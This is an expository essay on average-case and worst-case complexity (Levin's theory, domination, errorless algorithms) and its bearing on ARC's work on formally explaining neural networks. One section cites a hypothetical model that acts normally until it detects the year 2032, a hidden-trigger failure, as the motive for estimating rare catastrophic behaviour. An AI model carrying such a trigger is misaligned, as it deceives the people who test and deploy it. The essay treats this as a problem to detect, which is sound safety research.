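# Average-Case and Worst-Case Standards for Explaining Computations

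## What it means to explain a computation, and why every case is too much to ask

Average-case and worst-case standards are two ways of judging a method that predicts what a computation will do. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input or instance, including the least favourable one. An average-case guarantee is weaker because it limits only the expected error, or the share of failures, when inputs or instances come from a stated probability distribution. Both notions belong to computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, and Leonid Levin developed a general theory of the average-case notion in the 1980s. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on keeping AI systems in line with what people intend, now faces the same choice in developing a formal theory of what it means to explain a neural network.

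### Computations and their averages

A computation is a fixed procedure that turns an input into an output. The simplest kind to reason about is the Boolean circuit, which *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) defines as a numbered list of nodes. Each node either copies one of n input bits or applies an operation such as AND, OR or XOR (which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1) to two earlier nodes. The value of the last node is the output. A program can also loop, but if its number of steps is capped, it can be rewritten as a circuit. A neural network works on real numbers. In the simplest design, the multilayer perceptron, each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights set by training, then applies a simple function to every entry, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

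If a circuit's n input bits are fair and random, its average output is the probability that it outputs 1, which is the fraction of the 2ⁿ possible inputs that make it output 1. For a neural network, the inputs might instead follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies this case.

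A single average can be more informative about a neural network than it seems, because one is free to choose what to average. The leading example in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 research statement, joins a model to a "catastrophe detector", a second program that reads the model's output and returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 if not. The average output of the pair is the probability of catastrophe. Averaging over random bits also allows for realistic inputs. For example, an image generator and an image classifier can be joined into one computation that takes random noise, turns it into pictures of animals, and classifies them.

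### Explanations as advice

An explanation in ARC's sense is a formal description of a computation's structure, meant for use by another algorithm, the estimator, rather than by people. The estimator takes the computation, the explanation and a tolerance, which sets both how accurate the answer should be and how long the estimator may run. It returns an estimate of the computation's average output. ARC allows the explanation to be about as long and as unreadable as the list of the network's weights.

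Christiano and colleagues introduce the estimator by comparing it with a proof verifier. A verifier takes a statement and a purported proof, and returns "true" or "false" if the proof is valid and no verdict otherwise. An estimator always returns a best guess. With no arguments, it returns a default answer, which it revises as arguments reveal structure that the default didn't account for.

A valid argument can make a particular estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are unknown quantities, each either +1 or −1, and we want to estimate their sum. With no information, the sensible guess is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the guess to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof doubles the error from 1 to 2. Christiano and colleagues expect this to happen with any estimator, however good, so at most, more explanation could reduce error on average.

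ARC also wants its estimators to be mechanistic, a term it has not formally defined. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator derives its answer from the computation's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a crude structural argument puts a circuit's average output over its 2ⁿ inputs at 0, and the estimator then runs the circuit on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate close to 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because it counts the hundred inputs it has checked and keeps its estimate of 0 for the rest. ARC holds that if the circuit does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should require that explanation before returning 1.

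### A circuit with a shared bit

ARC's smallest example is the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), with three fair random bits. The default method, which Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence, is to multiply the probabilities of two events if nothing is known about how they are related. Each inner AND gives 1 with probability 1/4, so the estimate for the whole circuit is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because the circuit outputs 1 only when all three bits are 1.

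The default estimate was wrong because x₂ feeds both inner gates. That fact is the explanation. Given it, the estimator can treat the two values of x₂ separately. When x₂ is 0, the output is 0. When x₂ is 1, the inner gates reduce to x₁ and x₃, which are independent and are both 1 a quarter of the time. Since x₂ is 1 half the time, the output is 1 with probability 1/8.

Shared inputs can also push the error the other way. Christiano and colleagues work through a three-bit circuit that ends in an XOR of two AND gates with a common input. If the inputs to each gate are treated as independent, each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 3/8 and the XOR with probability 30/64. The XOR's true probability is 2/8, because the AND gates tend to have the same output and an XOR outputs 1 only when its inputs differ.

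Explanations also come in degrees. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates on 8 bits that outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs, for no obvious reason. ARC scores an explanation in bits, as the information needed to state it plus the surprise that remains afterwards. With no explanation, the score is 256 bits, one for each input. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which outputs 1 three-quarters of the time on random inputs, lowers the score to about 107. Noticing that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half lowers it to 23 and leaves no surprise, because "something or its negation" is always true. This last explanation amounts to a proof, while the one about the OR gate removes more than half the surprise without proving anything.

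### What the worst case demands

Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class P contains the problems that fast algorithms can solve, and NP contains those whose proposed solutions a fast algorithm can check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a column on mathematics and AI, gives the example of splitting a large number into its prime factors, which is hard as far as anyone knows, while checking the factors takes one multiplication. To solve a problem in this sense, an algorithm must be right and fast on every instance, so the worst instance of each size sets the running time.

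The NP problem that matters most for explanation is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. Checking a proposed input is easy, since one only has to run the circuit, but finding one may be hard. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. It remains NP-complete even for circuits with just two layers of gates, as Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. Most researchers think the two differ, and the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives that a probability of 96%. However, OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that satisfiability requires time that grows exponentially.

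An estimator that gives the exact average output of every circuit also gives the number of inputs that satisfy it, which is the average times 2ⁿ. Counting solutions like this defines a class called #P ("sharp P"). It is at least as hard as anything in NP, since whoever can count the solutions can tell whether there are any. It is probably much harder. Computational Complexity recalls Toda's theorem, which shows that a whole hierarchy of classes built on NP reduces to counting. No one has proved that fast counting is impossible. The nearest result came in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no polynomial-size circuit of additions and multiplications computes the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries that is as hard to compute as any #P problem. Ordinary circuits may be more powerful than these algebraic ones, so it is still possible that they can count quickly.

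Allowing approximate answers does not remove the difficulty if they must be within a fixed factor of the true probability. Suppose an estimator is guaranteed to be within a factor of two for every circuit. If no input satisfies the circuit, the probability is 0 and the estimator must answer exactly 0. If at least one of the 2ⁿ inputs does, the probability is at least 2⁻ⁿ and the answer must be at least half of that, which is greater than 0. Checking whether the answer is 0 therefore determines whether the circuit is satisfiable. The same argument works for a factor of a thousand. A neural network with suitable weights can simulate any circuit, so the difficulty extends to networks if the guarantee must cover every possible setting of the weights.

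This argument has a gap, because the hardness results apply to finding a circuit's average from the circuit alone, whereas ARC's estimator is also given an explanation. One satisfying input, given as the explanation, is enough to show that a probability is not zero. An unrestricted explanation could even contain the answer, and the estimator would only have to copy it. If P and NP differ, no fast procedure can both find and use good explanations for every circuit, because such a procedure would solve satisfiability, but this does not show that some circuits lack good explanations.

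ARC closes the loophole by fixing one explanation in advance and then asking the estimator many questions. This setup is part of its matching sampling principle, the conjecture that a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation can do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. But the worst-case problem returns, because a question might be the full text of an arbitrary program, and an explanation written beforehand would not help with that program. ARC calls accuracy on every question "too much to ask for" and requires it only on average over questions.

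Proof runs into a related problem in practice. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on a simple algorithmic task and wrote several formal proofs of lower bounds on its accuracy. The longest proof checks every input and gives the exact accuracy, the shortest shows only that accuracy is at least 0%, and in between, shorter proofs give looser bounds. ARC, which supported the work, says the bounds are loose because a proof must account for every way parts of the network might interact, including interactions that don't affect its behaviour, and use the worst case for each. ARC's own estimate for the same network approximates those interactions instead of bounding them, and is much closer to the true accuracy. This is only one toy model, but the difficulty is general, because it is hard to prove that structure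 is absent. For example, nobody has proved that the digits of π are evenly distributed, though everyone expects that they are.

### Additive and relative error

The hardness results don't rule out estimating a circuit's average output with small additive error, which is the distance between the estimate and the truth. This takes little computation. Running the circuit on N random inputs and taking the mean gives a typical error of at most 1/(2√N), regardless of the circuit or how many possible inputs it has. ARC considers a circuit on 100 bits whose average is about 0.49, where a naive argument predicts 0.5. With 10,000 samples the typical error is about 0.005, small enough to detect the discrepancy of 0.01. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 26,500 samples are enough to get within 0.01 with 99% confidence, even though the circuit has roughly 10³⁰ possible inputs.

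So sampling is guaranteed to estimate the average of every circuit to within a fixed additive error, unless the draw is unlucky. This doesn't explain the average, because it gives no reason why the average has the value it does. But it does make the worst case tractable when a fixed additive error is allowed, though the worst case remains intractable for exact answers and for relative error.

Estimates of rare events should be judged by relative error, which is the distance between the estimate and the true value, divided by the true value. If a model fails catastrophically once in a million runs, an estimator that always answers "never" is useless, yet its additive error is only 0.000001. Drawing N samples gives a relative error of about 1/√(pN) for an event of probability p, so estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10% takes about 100 million samples. Wu and colleagues point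 out that when the probability is below 1/N, sampling does worse on average than guessing zero. In an extreme case from Christiano and colleagues, telling a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples.

Knowledge of structure can get around this in favourable cases. Suppose the catastrophe detector returns 1 only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million runs. The probability of catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need around 10¹⁸ runs to observe a catastrophe, whereas ARC estimates that measuring the three conditions separately would take roughly 3 million. This method depends on the conditions being independent. If one hidden cause triggers all three, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, which is 10¹² times the estimate.

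### Why anyone wants such explanations

The practical motive is to predict or catch bad behaviour in AI models that testing misses. Developers mostly judge a model by running it on test inputs, which gives them little evidence about how it will behave on different kinds of input. ARC's executive director argues in *Returning to ARC* that without understanding why a network works, people cannot know which changes in its inputs would make it stop working. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Such a failure may be too improbable to appear in tests but become common once circumstances change.

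A personal overview written for ARC by one of its researchers describes the remedy ARC hopes for. Researchers would record structure as training adds it to the network, turn the record into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. They could do this without observing a single catastrophic sample. A second use, mechanistic anomaly detection, would flag individual inputs on which a model's output looks fine but arises for an unusual reason.

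### The argument for relaxing the demand

A guarantee for every case looks unattainable, so a theory of explanation needs a weaker standard. The natural candidate is accuracy on average.

1. Worst-case explanation is out of reach.
2. Accuracy on average is within reach.
3. Accuracy on average is enough for the intended uses.
4. So the relaxed goal is the right one.

The first premise holds for exact and relative estimation if P and NP differ. Some evidence supports the second, since Wu and colleagues beat sampling on wide networks with random weights. But ARC itself stresses that their methods break down as networks get deeper, and trained networks don't have random weights. ARC's executive director thinks it very likely that good explanations exist, but less than 50% likely that they can be found with reasonable resources. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious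 goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

The third premise is the least secure, and it can fail even if the second is true. The conclusion follows only if the kind of average accuracy that researchers can achieve is also the kind that the use requires, and the two can differ. For example, an estimator might have a small additive error averaged over random networks, while the person deciding whether to release a model needs a small relative error on a very rare event for one particular network.

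## Levin's distributional problems and the meaning of "efficient on average"

An average depends on the distribution and, less obviously, on the quantity being averaged. Complexity theorists faced both choices in the 1970s and 1980s, when they looked for algorithms that solve NP-complete problems quickly on typical instances and slowly only on rare ones. Some problems turned out to be surprisingly easy in this sense. One example in Gurevich's *Average Case Completeness* (1991) is three-colouring, which asks whether the vertices of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. The problem is NP-complete, but ordinary trial and error solves it on a random graph in about 197 steps on average, because most random graphs contain four vertices that are all joined to one another and so need four colours.

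Levin wanted to know which problems stay hard on average and how to show it. His paper, *Average Case Complete Problems*, appeared as a one-page conference abstract in 1984 and a two-page article in 1986. It hardly explains its definitions, so the reasons for them come from later expositions, chiefly Goldreich's *Notes on Levin's Theory of Average-Case Complexity* and Bogdanov and Trevisan's *Average-Case Complexity* (2008).

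### Problems paired with distributions

A distributional problem is a pair (L, D), where L is a decision problem (a yes-or-no question about strings of bits) and D is a probability distribution over its instances. Levin used a single distribution over strings of all lengths. In his "uniform" distribution, length n has probability proportional to 1/n², and all strings of the same length are equally likely. Bogdanov and Trevisan instead use a separate distribution Dₙ for each size n, as people usually do in studying random graphs or random formulas.

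The two conventions are essentially equivalent, but a single distribution can make an exponential-time algorithm look efficient on average. Goldreich considers one that gives each n-bit string a probability proportional to 2⁻³ⁿ. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on every n-bit string then has a constant average running time, because all the n-bit strings together contribute an amount proportional to only 2ⁿ × 2⁻³ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ. The average stays small because long inputs, on which the algorithm is impractically slow, are so rare. Levin's 1/n² falls slowly enough to avoid this problem.

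Levin also allowed only polynomial-time computable distributions, meaning those for which a fast algorithm can take any string x and compute the total probability of all strings up to and including x in dictionary order. *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity* (Ben-David, Chor and colleagues, 1989) proposed a wider class, the samplable distributions, for which a fast randomized algorithm can generate instances with the right probabilities. Every computable distribution is samplable, because an algorithm can pick a random number between 0 and 1 and use binary search to find the string at which the running total passes it. The converse probably fails. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast test can tell from random. A fast algorithm can sample its outputs, but computing the probability of a particular output means counting the short strings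 that produce it. Bogdanov and Trevisan note that the two classes coincide only if fast algorithms can solve every counting problem in #P.

### Why the distribution needs a limit

In *Notes for Lecture 23*, Trevisan (2008) gives a practical argument for limiting the distributions: somebody had to generate the instances, so if we assume the solver has limited computing power, we should assume the source does too.

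The other argument is mathematical. Without any limit on distributions, the average case is the same as the worst case, because under one particular distribution every decidable problem is as hard on average as it is in the worst case. Levin proved this first, and Bogdanov and Trevisan present a later proof by Li and Vitányi. The proof gives each string x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Suppose a fast algorithm is wrong with probability at most 1/n³ on strings of length n. If it is wrong on any n-bit string, a short program can print the first such string in dictionary order: it goes through the n-bit strings in order, compares the algorithm's answer with the correct one, and stops at the first disagreement. Apart from a fixed amount of code, the program needs only the number n, which takes about log n + 2 log log n bits. The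 string therefore has probability at least about 1/(n log² n), which for large n exceeds 1/n³ and contradicts the assumed error bound. So the algorithm can be wrong only on short strings, of which there are finitely many, and a lookup table can correct those.

This distribution puts weight on the inputs where the algorithm first goes wrong, as an adversary who knew the algorithm would. It can do this because K(x) ignores how long the program takes to produce x, which is also why no efficient process could generate instances this way. An average-case guarantee is therefore easier to achieve than a worst-case one only if something limits how the inputs are chosen.

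### What goes wrong with expected running time

Trevisan (2014), in *Notes for Lecture 8 & 9*, uses a small example to show why "fast on average" cannot simply mean that the expected running time is at most polynomial in n. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. Under the uniform distribution, the exceptional input has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so it adds about 1 step to the expected time. For n = 50, the expected time is about 2,501 steps.

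If the same algorithm runs on a machine that squares every running time, the ordinary inputs take n⁴ steps, which is still polynomial, but the exceptional input takes 2²ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the expected time. For n = 50, the expected time is more than 10¹⁵ steps, even though every input but one still finishes within 6.25 million steps. Slowdowns like this are common. Goldreich points out that squaring can occur when a Turing machine with one tape simulates a machine with two. Worst-case polynomial time doesn't have this problem, since the square of a polynomial is a polynomial.

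A program with polynomial expected time can also become exponentially slow in expectation when it calls a subroutine, even one that runs in polynomial time in the worst case. In an example of Goldreich's, a program takes 2^(n/2) steps on a 2^(−n/2) share of inputs and n² steps on the rest, so its expected time is about n². In a run of t steps, it sends one query of length √t to a subroutine that takes time cubic in the query's length, or t^(3/2) steps. On the slow inputs the subroutine takes 2^(3n/4) steps, which raises the program's expected time to at least 2^(n/4).

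The median running time is more robust, but it counts too many algorithms as efficient. An algorithm that takes n² steps on two thirds of its inputs and 2ⁿ on the others has a polynomial median, although it is useless on a third of its inputs. Using the 99th percentile instead only replaces one arbitrary cutoff with another. Bogdanov and Trevisan recall that the cryptographer Adi Shamir discussed the same difficulty in 1979 from the attacker's side. If an attack is quick on two thirds of the keys, the system is insecure, however large the attack's expected running time is.

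### Levin's definition

Levin's solution is to shrink the running time before averaging it. An algorithm with running time t(x) is polynomial on average if, for some fixed ε > 0,

E[t(x)^ε] = O(n),

where the expectation is over instances x from Dₙ and O(n) means at most a constant times n.

In Trevisan's example, ε = 1/4 works. The ordinary inputs contribute at most (n²)^(1/4) = √n, and the exceptional one contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 2^(n/4) = 2^(−3n/4), which is negligible. On the squaring machine, the ordinary inputs contribute at most n and the exceptional one contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 2^(n/2) = 2^(−n/2), so the same ε still works. In general, if a slower machine raises running times to the power k, replacing ε with ε/k restores the original bound. The algorithm that is slow on a third of its inputs fails the test for every ε, because those inputs alone contribute 2^(εn)/3.

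Levin's definition looks odd at first, but Goldreich defends it well. An algorithm runs in worst-case polynomial time if t(x) ≤ n^c for every x, which can also be written as t(x)^(1/c) ≤ n. Averaging the left side of the first inequality gives the naive definition, and averaging the left side of the second gives Levin's. Since the two inequalities are equivalent, worst-case theory gives no reason to start from the first.

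There is an equivalent form that is easier to picture. An algorithm is polynomial on average exactly when, for some ε > 0 and some polynomial p,

Pr[t(x) ≥ T] ≤ p(n)/T^ε

for every n and T. It may be extremely slow on some inputs, as long as slower inputs are correspondingly rarer. To get from Levin's form to this one, apply Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches k times its mean with probability at most 1/k) to t(x)^ε. To go back, add up the tail probabilities, using a smaller exponent so that the sum stays polynomial. With p(n) = n and ε = 1/4, for example, the algorithm takes n⁸ steps or more on at most a 1/n share of inputs, and n¹² or more on at most a 1/n² share.

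Goldreich now prefers a different definition, based on typical running time. It requires a single polynomial that the running time exceeds only with negligible probability, meaning a probability that shrinks faster than 1/q(n) for every polynomial q. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps on an n^(−log n) share of inputs and n² steps on the rest meets this definition but not Levin's. An algorithm whose probability of running for more than T steps is exactly n/T^(1/4) meets Levin's definition but not Goldreich's, because it exceeds any given polynomial on a non-negligible share of inputs. The first algorithm suits someone who will give up on a few instances, while the second suits someone willing to wait longer for the harder ones.

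### Reductions and domination

To show that problem B is at least as hard as problem A, complexity theorists use a reduction, a fast procedure f that turns each instance x of A into an instance f(x) of B with the same answer. If an algorithm for B is fast in the worst case, combining it with f gives an algorithm for A that is also fast in the worst case. But if the algorithm for B is fast only on average, the combined algorithm may not be fast on average for A, because f may send common instances of A to the rare instances of B on which the algorithm is slow.

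For example, suppose an algorithm for some problem L takes 2ⁿ steps on n-bit strings that begin with n/2 zeros, and n² steps on all others. Under the uniform distribution, only a 2^(−n/2) share of strings begin that way, so the algorithm is polynomial on average (ε = 1/2 works). Let D be a distribution that produces only strings beginning with n/2 zeros, all equally likely. Leaving every instance unchanged is a valid worst-case reduction from (L, D) to L with the uniform distribution, but under D the algorithm always takes 2ⁿ steps.

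Levin's additional condition, domination, excludes such cases. If x comes from Dₙ and D′ is the distribution of the second problem, there must be a polynomial p for which

Pr[f(x) = y] ≤ p(n) · D′(y)

for every instance y. In the example, D gives each of its strings a probability of 2^(−n/2) and the uniform distribution gives it 2⁻ⁿ. The ratio is 2^(n/2), which outgrows every polynomial. The condition is one-sided, so D′ may put most of its weight on instances that f never produces.

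Because of domination, a good algorithm for the second problem is also good for the first. Suppose the bad instances for that algorithm have total probability at most δ/p(n) under D′. Summing the inequality over those instances shows that f(x) is bad with probability at most p(n) × δ/p(n) = δ. This holds whether "bad" means slow, undecided or wrong, so the same reductions work for several definitions of average-case efficiency. The same inequality also limits how much an error rate can grow when the distribution of inputs changes.

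Some of the most familiar reductions violate domination. The standard way to find a solution with a yes-or-no algorithm is to build it bit by bit, asking at each stage whether some solution begins with the bits found so far. Ben-David and colleagues point out that halfway through, the query contains n/2 bits of an actual solution. If the yes-or-no problem comes with random prefixes, as would be natural, that query is rarer than the original instance by a factor of more than 2^(n/2). An algorithm that is good on random prefixes could fail on all such queries. Their own reduction first adds random constraints, so that with reasonable probability exactly one solution remains, and then asks separately for each bit of that solution. If all n bit positions are equally likely in the second problem, asking for a particular bit lowers the query's probability by only a factor of n.

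### A complete problem

DistNP is the class of distributional problems (L, D) in which L is in NP and D is polynomial-time computable. A problem in DistNP is complete if every other problem in the class reduces to it with domination. If a complete problem has an algorithm that is polynomial on average, then every problem in DistNP has one. Otherwise, some problems in NP are hard even on average. This possibility distinguishes some of the five worlds that Russell Impagliazzo later described.

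The standard example is bounded halting. An instance consists of a machine M, an input x and a time limit t, and the question is whether M accepts x within t steps. M is nondeterministic, meaning that it may guess along the way, and it accepts if any sequence of guesses leads to acceptance. To generate a random instance, one picks the lengths at random and then fills in M and x with random bits, which gives the instance a probability of about 2^(−|M|) × 2^(−|x|), up to a polynomial factor. (The bars denote length in bits.)

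In the worst case, completeness is almost immediate. Every problem L in NP has a machine M_L that guesses a solution and checks it, so we can reduce L by mapping x to the instance (M_L, x, t) for a large enough t. This reduction fails in the average case because it copies x unchanged, and x has a probability of only about 2^(−|x|) in the new problem. If D makes x much more likely than that, as in the example with the n/2 zeros, domination does not hold.

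Compressing the strings solves this problem. In the example, dropping the zeros leaves n/2 bits, which have probability 2^(−n/2) under the uniform distribution, the same as the original string had under D. A general method works for every computable distribution. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the strings in dictionary order, giving each x a stretch as long as its probability. The codeword for a likely string is an initial 1, which marks it as compressed, followed by the binary digits that the two ends of its stretch share. In Goldreich's example, the string 1011 has the stretch from 0.10000 to 0.10101111 in binary, or from 0.5 to about 0.68. The ends share the digits 10, so the codeword is 110. The longer the stretch, the fewer digits its ends can share, so the codeword for x has at most 1 + log₂(1/D(x)) bits. Unlikely strings stay as they are, with a 0 added in front.

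The reduction maps x to (M′, C(x), t), where C(x) is the codeword and M′ is a machine that guesses x, checks that its codeword is C(x), and then runs M_L on x. C(x) is short whenever x is likely, so random bits produce C(x) with probability at least about D(x), and domination holds. The proof uses Levin's restriction on distributions only to compute the two ends of the stretch.

This result is asymptotic and may guarantee very little in practice. The random instance must also contain the description of M′, which lowers the instance's probability by a factor of about 2^(|M′|). If M′ is 1,000 bits long, that factor is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. It counts as a constant because it doesn't grow with n, but an algorithm for bounded halting would need an extremely small failure rate before the reduction guaranteed anything about L.

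Levin's own complete problem was a tiling puzzle, which Gurevich reconstructs. Each tile is a square with a label on every side. Given a set of tiles and the start of a first row, the question is whether one can complete an n × n square so that touching sides match. One generates the first row by repeatedly picking a random tile from those that fit. The tiles can encode a machine so that each row represents the machine's state one step after the previous row, and the square has a valid tiling exactly when the machine can run for n steps.

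Impagliazzo and Levin later proved that any problem complete for DistNP is also complete for the wider class with samplable distributions. But complete problems have been hard to find. The University of Ottawa's *Computational Complexity Lecture 11* (2023) calls the list very short and notes that it lacks most of the random problems researchers care about. Goldreich reports that all natural NP-complete problems do have complete versions, but with contrived distributions.

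Domination is a large part of the difficulty. One of Trevisan's exercises illustrates this with random 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment satisfies every clause when each clause is an OR of three randomly chosen variables or their negations. A reduction from formulas with 15n clauses to formulas with 30n clauses that keeps the number of variables n misses domination by a factor of at least about 3.7ⁿ, because satisfiable formulas are much rarer among the latter. Gurevich proved a broader limit for distributions in which every large instance is extremely unlikely, such as random graphs that include each edge with probability 1/2. Deterministic reductions cannot prove an NP problem with such a distribution complete unless every problem that nondeterministic machines can solve in exponential time can also be solved deterministically in exponential time. This is because the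 reduction must map likely instances to likely instances, and the only likely instances under such a distribution are short enough to solve by brute force. Reductions that use random bits can avoid this limit by spreading one likely instance over many unlikely ones, and Venkatesan and Levin used such a reduction to prove that a random graph-colouring problem is complete.

### Errorless and erring algorithms

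Levin's condition is about running time, whereas ARC's estimators have a time budget and may be inaccurate. The two are connected because an algorithm with a time limit fails on instances it can't finish in time. An errorless algorithm never gives a wrong answer but may output "don't know" on a small share of instances. An errorless scheme is a single algorithm that achieves this for any chosen failure rate δ, in time polynomial in n/δ.

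Bogdanov and Trevisan prove that a distributional problem has an errorless scheme exactly when it has an algorithm that is polynomial on average. Given such an algorithm, the scheme runs it for (p(n)/δ)^(1/ε) steps and answers "don't know" if it hasn't finished. By the tail bound, this happens on at most a δ share of instances. Conversely, given a scheme, the algorithm runs it with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on until it gives an answer. Later rounds take longer, but at most a 2⁻ᵏ share of instances remain after k rounds, which is the trade-off Levin's definition requires. The process ends on every instance x because once δ is smaller than the probability of x, a "don't know" on x would exceed the permitted failure rate.

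An erring algorithm always answers but may be wrong, without warning, on a small share of instances. Any errorless algorithm becomes an erring one if it guesses instead of saying "don't know", so erring algorithms are at least as easy to find. They can be much easier to find, as the Ottawa lecture shows with the problem of finding cliques in random graphs. A clique is a set of vertices with an edge between every pair. In a random graph with a million vertices, where each possible edge is present with probability 1/2, a clique of 50 vertices almost never occurs. An algorithm that always answers "no" without examining the graph is therefore an excellent erring algorithm. An errorless algorithm can answer "no" only if it has a proof that the particular graph contains no such clique, and nobody knows an efficient way to find such a proof for most graphs.

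To test for much larger cliques, one can write the graph as a table with 1 for each edge and on the diagonal, and −1 for each missing edge. If the graph has a clique of size k, the table's spectral norm, a measure of how much it can stretch a vector, is at least k. For a random graph with n vertices, the norm is almost always at most 10√n, which is 10,000 for a million vertices. So to test a million-vertex graph for a clique of more than 10,000 vertices, one can compute the norm and answer "no" if it is at most 10,000 and "don't know" otherwise.

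Now suppose someone has secretly added a clique of 20,000 vertices to the graph. The algorithm that always answers "no" is wrong, but its output is the same as when it was right. The errorless algorithm returns "don't know" because the clique raised the norm. The user then knows to examine this graph more closely, as one would also want from a method for flagging individual outputs of a neural network. The distribution determines only how often the errorless algorithm returns "don't know". Each "no" it returns is proved for the particular graph, so it is correct however the graph was chosen.

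Advice can help an errorless algorithm, much as ARC hopes explanations will help an estimator. In random 3SAT with more than 6n clauses, almost every formula is unsatisfiable, but the best efficient errorless algorithms can prove unsatisfiability only when there are about n^1.5 clauses or more. According to the Ottawa lecture, Feige, Kim and Ofek found a method in 2008 that needs only about n^1.4 clauses if it is given a short certificate. The method can't find the certificate efficiently, but no certificate can make it declare a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. ARC's estimators lack this protection because even a valid argument can make an estimate worse.

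It is unclear how much errorless and erring algorithms differ in power for NP as a whole. Impagliazzo asked whether efficient erring algorithms for all of distributional NP would imply efficient errorless ones. Hirahara and Santhanam (2022), in *Errorless Versus Error-Prone Average-Case Complexity*, connect a version of this question to another old one, whether NP-complete problems have instance checkers. An instance checker tests a program's answer on one input by running the program on other inputs, and must not accept a wrong answer even if the program is faulty on every input. Current work still treats the two notions separately. For example, Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, prove one of their equivalences once for each notion.

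The difference between errorless algorithms and those that may err has large consequences for at least one problem. Liu and Pass (2023), in *Toward Basing Cryptography on the Hardness of EXP*, study the problem of deciding whether a string has a short description, under a measure of Levin's that also counts the time needed to produce the string. They prove that this problem is hard for errorless algorithms exactly when exponential time is more powerful than randomized polynomial time, a worst-case statement that most researchers believe. They also prove that it is hard for algorithms that may err exactly when one-way functions exist, at least for infinitely many input sizes. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on random outputs, and most of cryptography depends on them.

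## What averaging gained in complexity theory, and where hardness remained

ARC hopes that accuracy on average is achievable, much as earlier researchers hoped to find algorithms that are fast on typical instances of NP-complete problems. They found such algorithms for some problems, but other problems in NP, including some that encryption relies on, apparently remain hard on average.

### Hard problems that are easy on random graphs

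A Hamiltonian path is a route through a graph that visits every vertex exactly once, and deciding whether a graph has one is NP-complete. Gurevich and Shelah, in *Expected Computation Time for Hamiltonian Path Problem* (1987), gave an algorithm that either finds such a path or shows that none exists. On a random graph with n vertices and a fixed probability p for each edge, it takes about cn/p steps on average, where c is a constant. The number of edges grows like n², so the algorithm examines only a small part of a large graph. No algorithm could do much better, because a path has n − 1 edges and finding each one requires checking about 1/p pairs of vertices.

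*Finding a Hamilton cycle fast on average using rotations and extensions* (2019) describes an earlier algorithm by Bollobás, Fenner and Frieze that shows how the average running time can be low even when no known method is fast on every graph. The algorithm looks for a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. It first tries a fast method, which extends a path one vertex at a time and rearranges it when it gets stuck. If this fails, it switches to an exponential-time search. The expected time is roughly the fast method's time plus the probability of failure times the slow method's time.

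Failures therefore have to be extremely rare. A standard exponential method takes about n²2ⁿ steps, or 3 × 10¹⁸ for n = 50. If the fast method failed on one graph in a million, running the exponential method on those graphs would still add about 3 × 10¹² steps to the average. To keep the average polynomial, the failure rate must shrink about as fast as 2⁻ⁿ.

Trial-and-error colouring is fast on average for a different reason. Herbert Wilf's 1984 paper *Backtrack* established that the average time for colouring with any fixed number of colours stays bounded however large the graph is. The algorithm colours the vertices in order and backs up whenever two neighbours have the same colour. With K colours, there are K^L ways to colour the first L vertices. Each way puts at least about L²/(2K) − L/2 pairs of vertices in the same colour, and it is valid only if none of those pairs has an edge. If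 each edge is present with probability 1/2, the expected number of valid partial colourings is at most

K^L × 2^(L/2 − L²/(2K)).

The number of choices grows exponentially in L, but the probability that a choice survives falls exponentially in L². With three colours, the bound is already about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at L = 20, so the search almost never gets that far and the remaining vertices don't matter.

This depends heavily on the density of the graph. Suppose a graph has 1,000 vertices and each has 10 neighbours on average, instead of about 500. The same calculation gives a peak of more than 10⁷⁰ partial colourings, at around the 330th vertex. The problem and algorithm are the same and the graphs are still random, but the average time is now exponential instead of constant. Gurevich and Shelah's result is also limited by density. A slightly modified version of their algorithm still runs in polynomial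 time on average as graphs get sparser, but only while p is larger than n⁻ᶜ for a small constant c.

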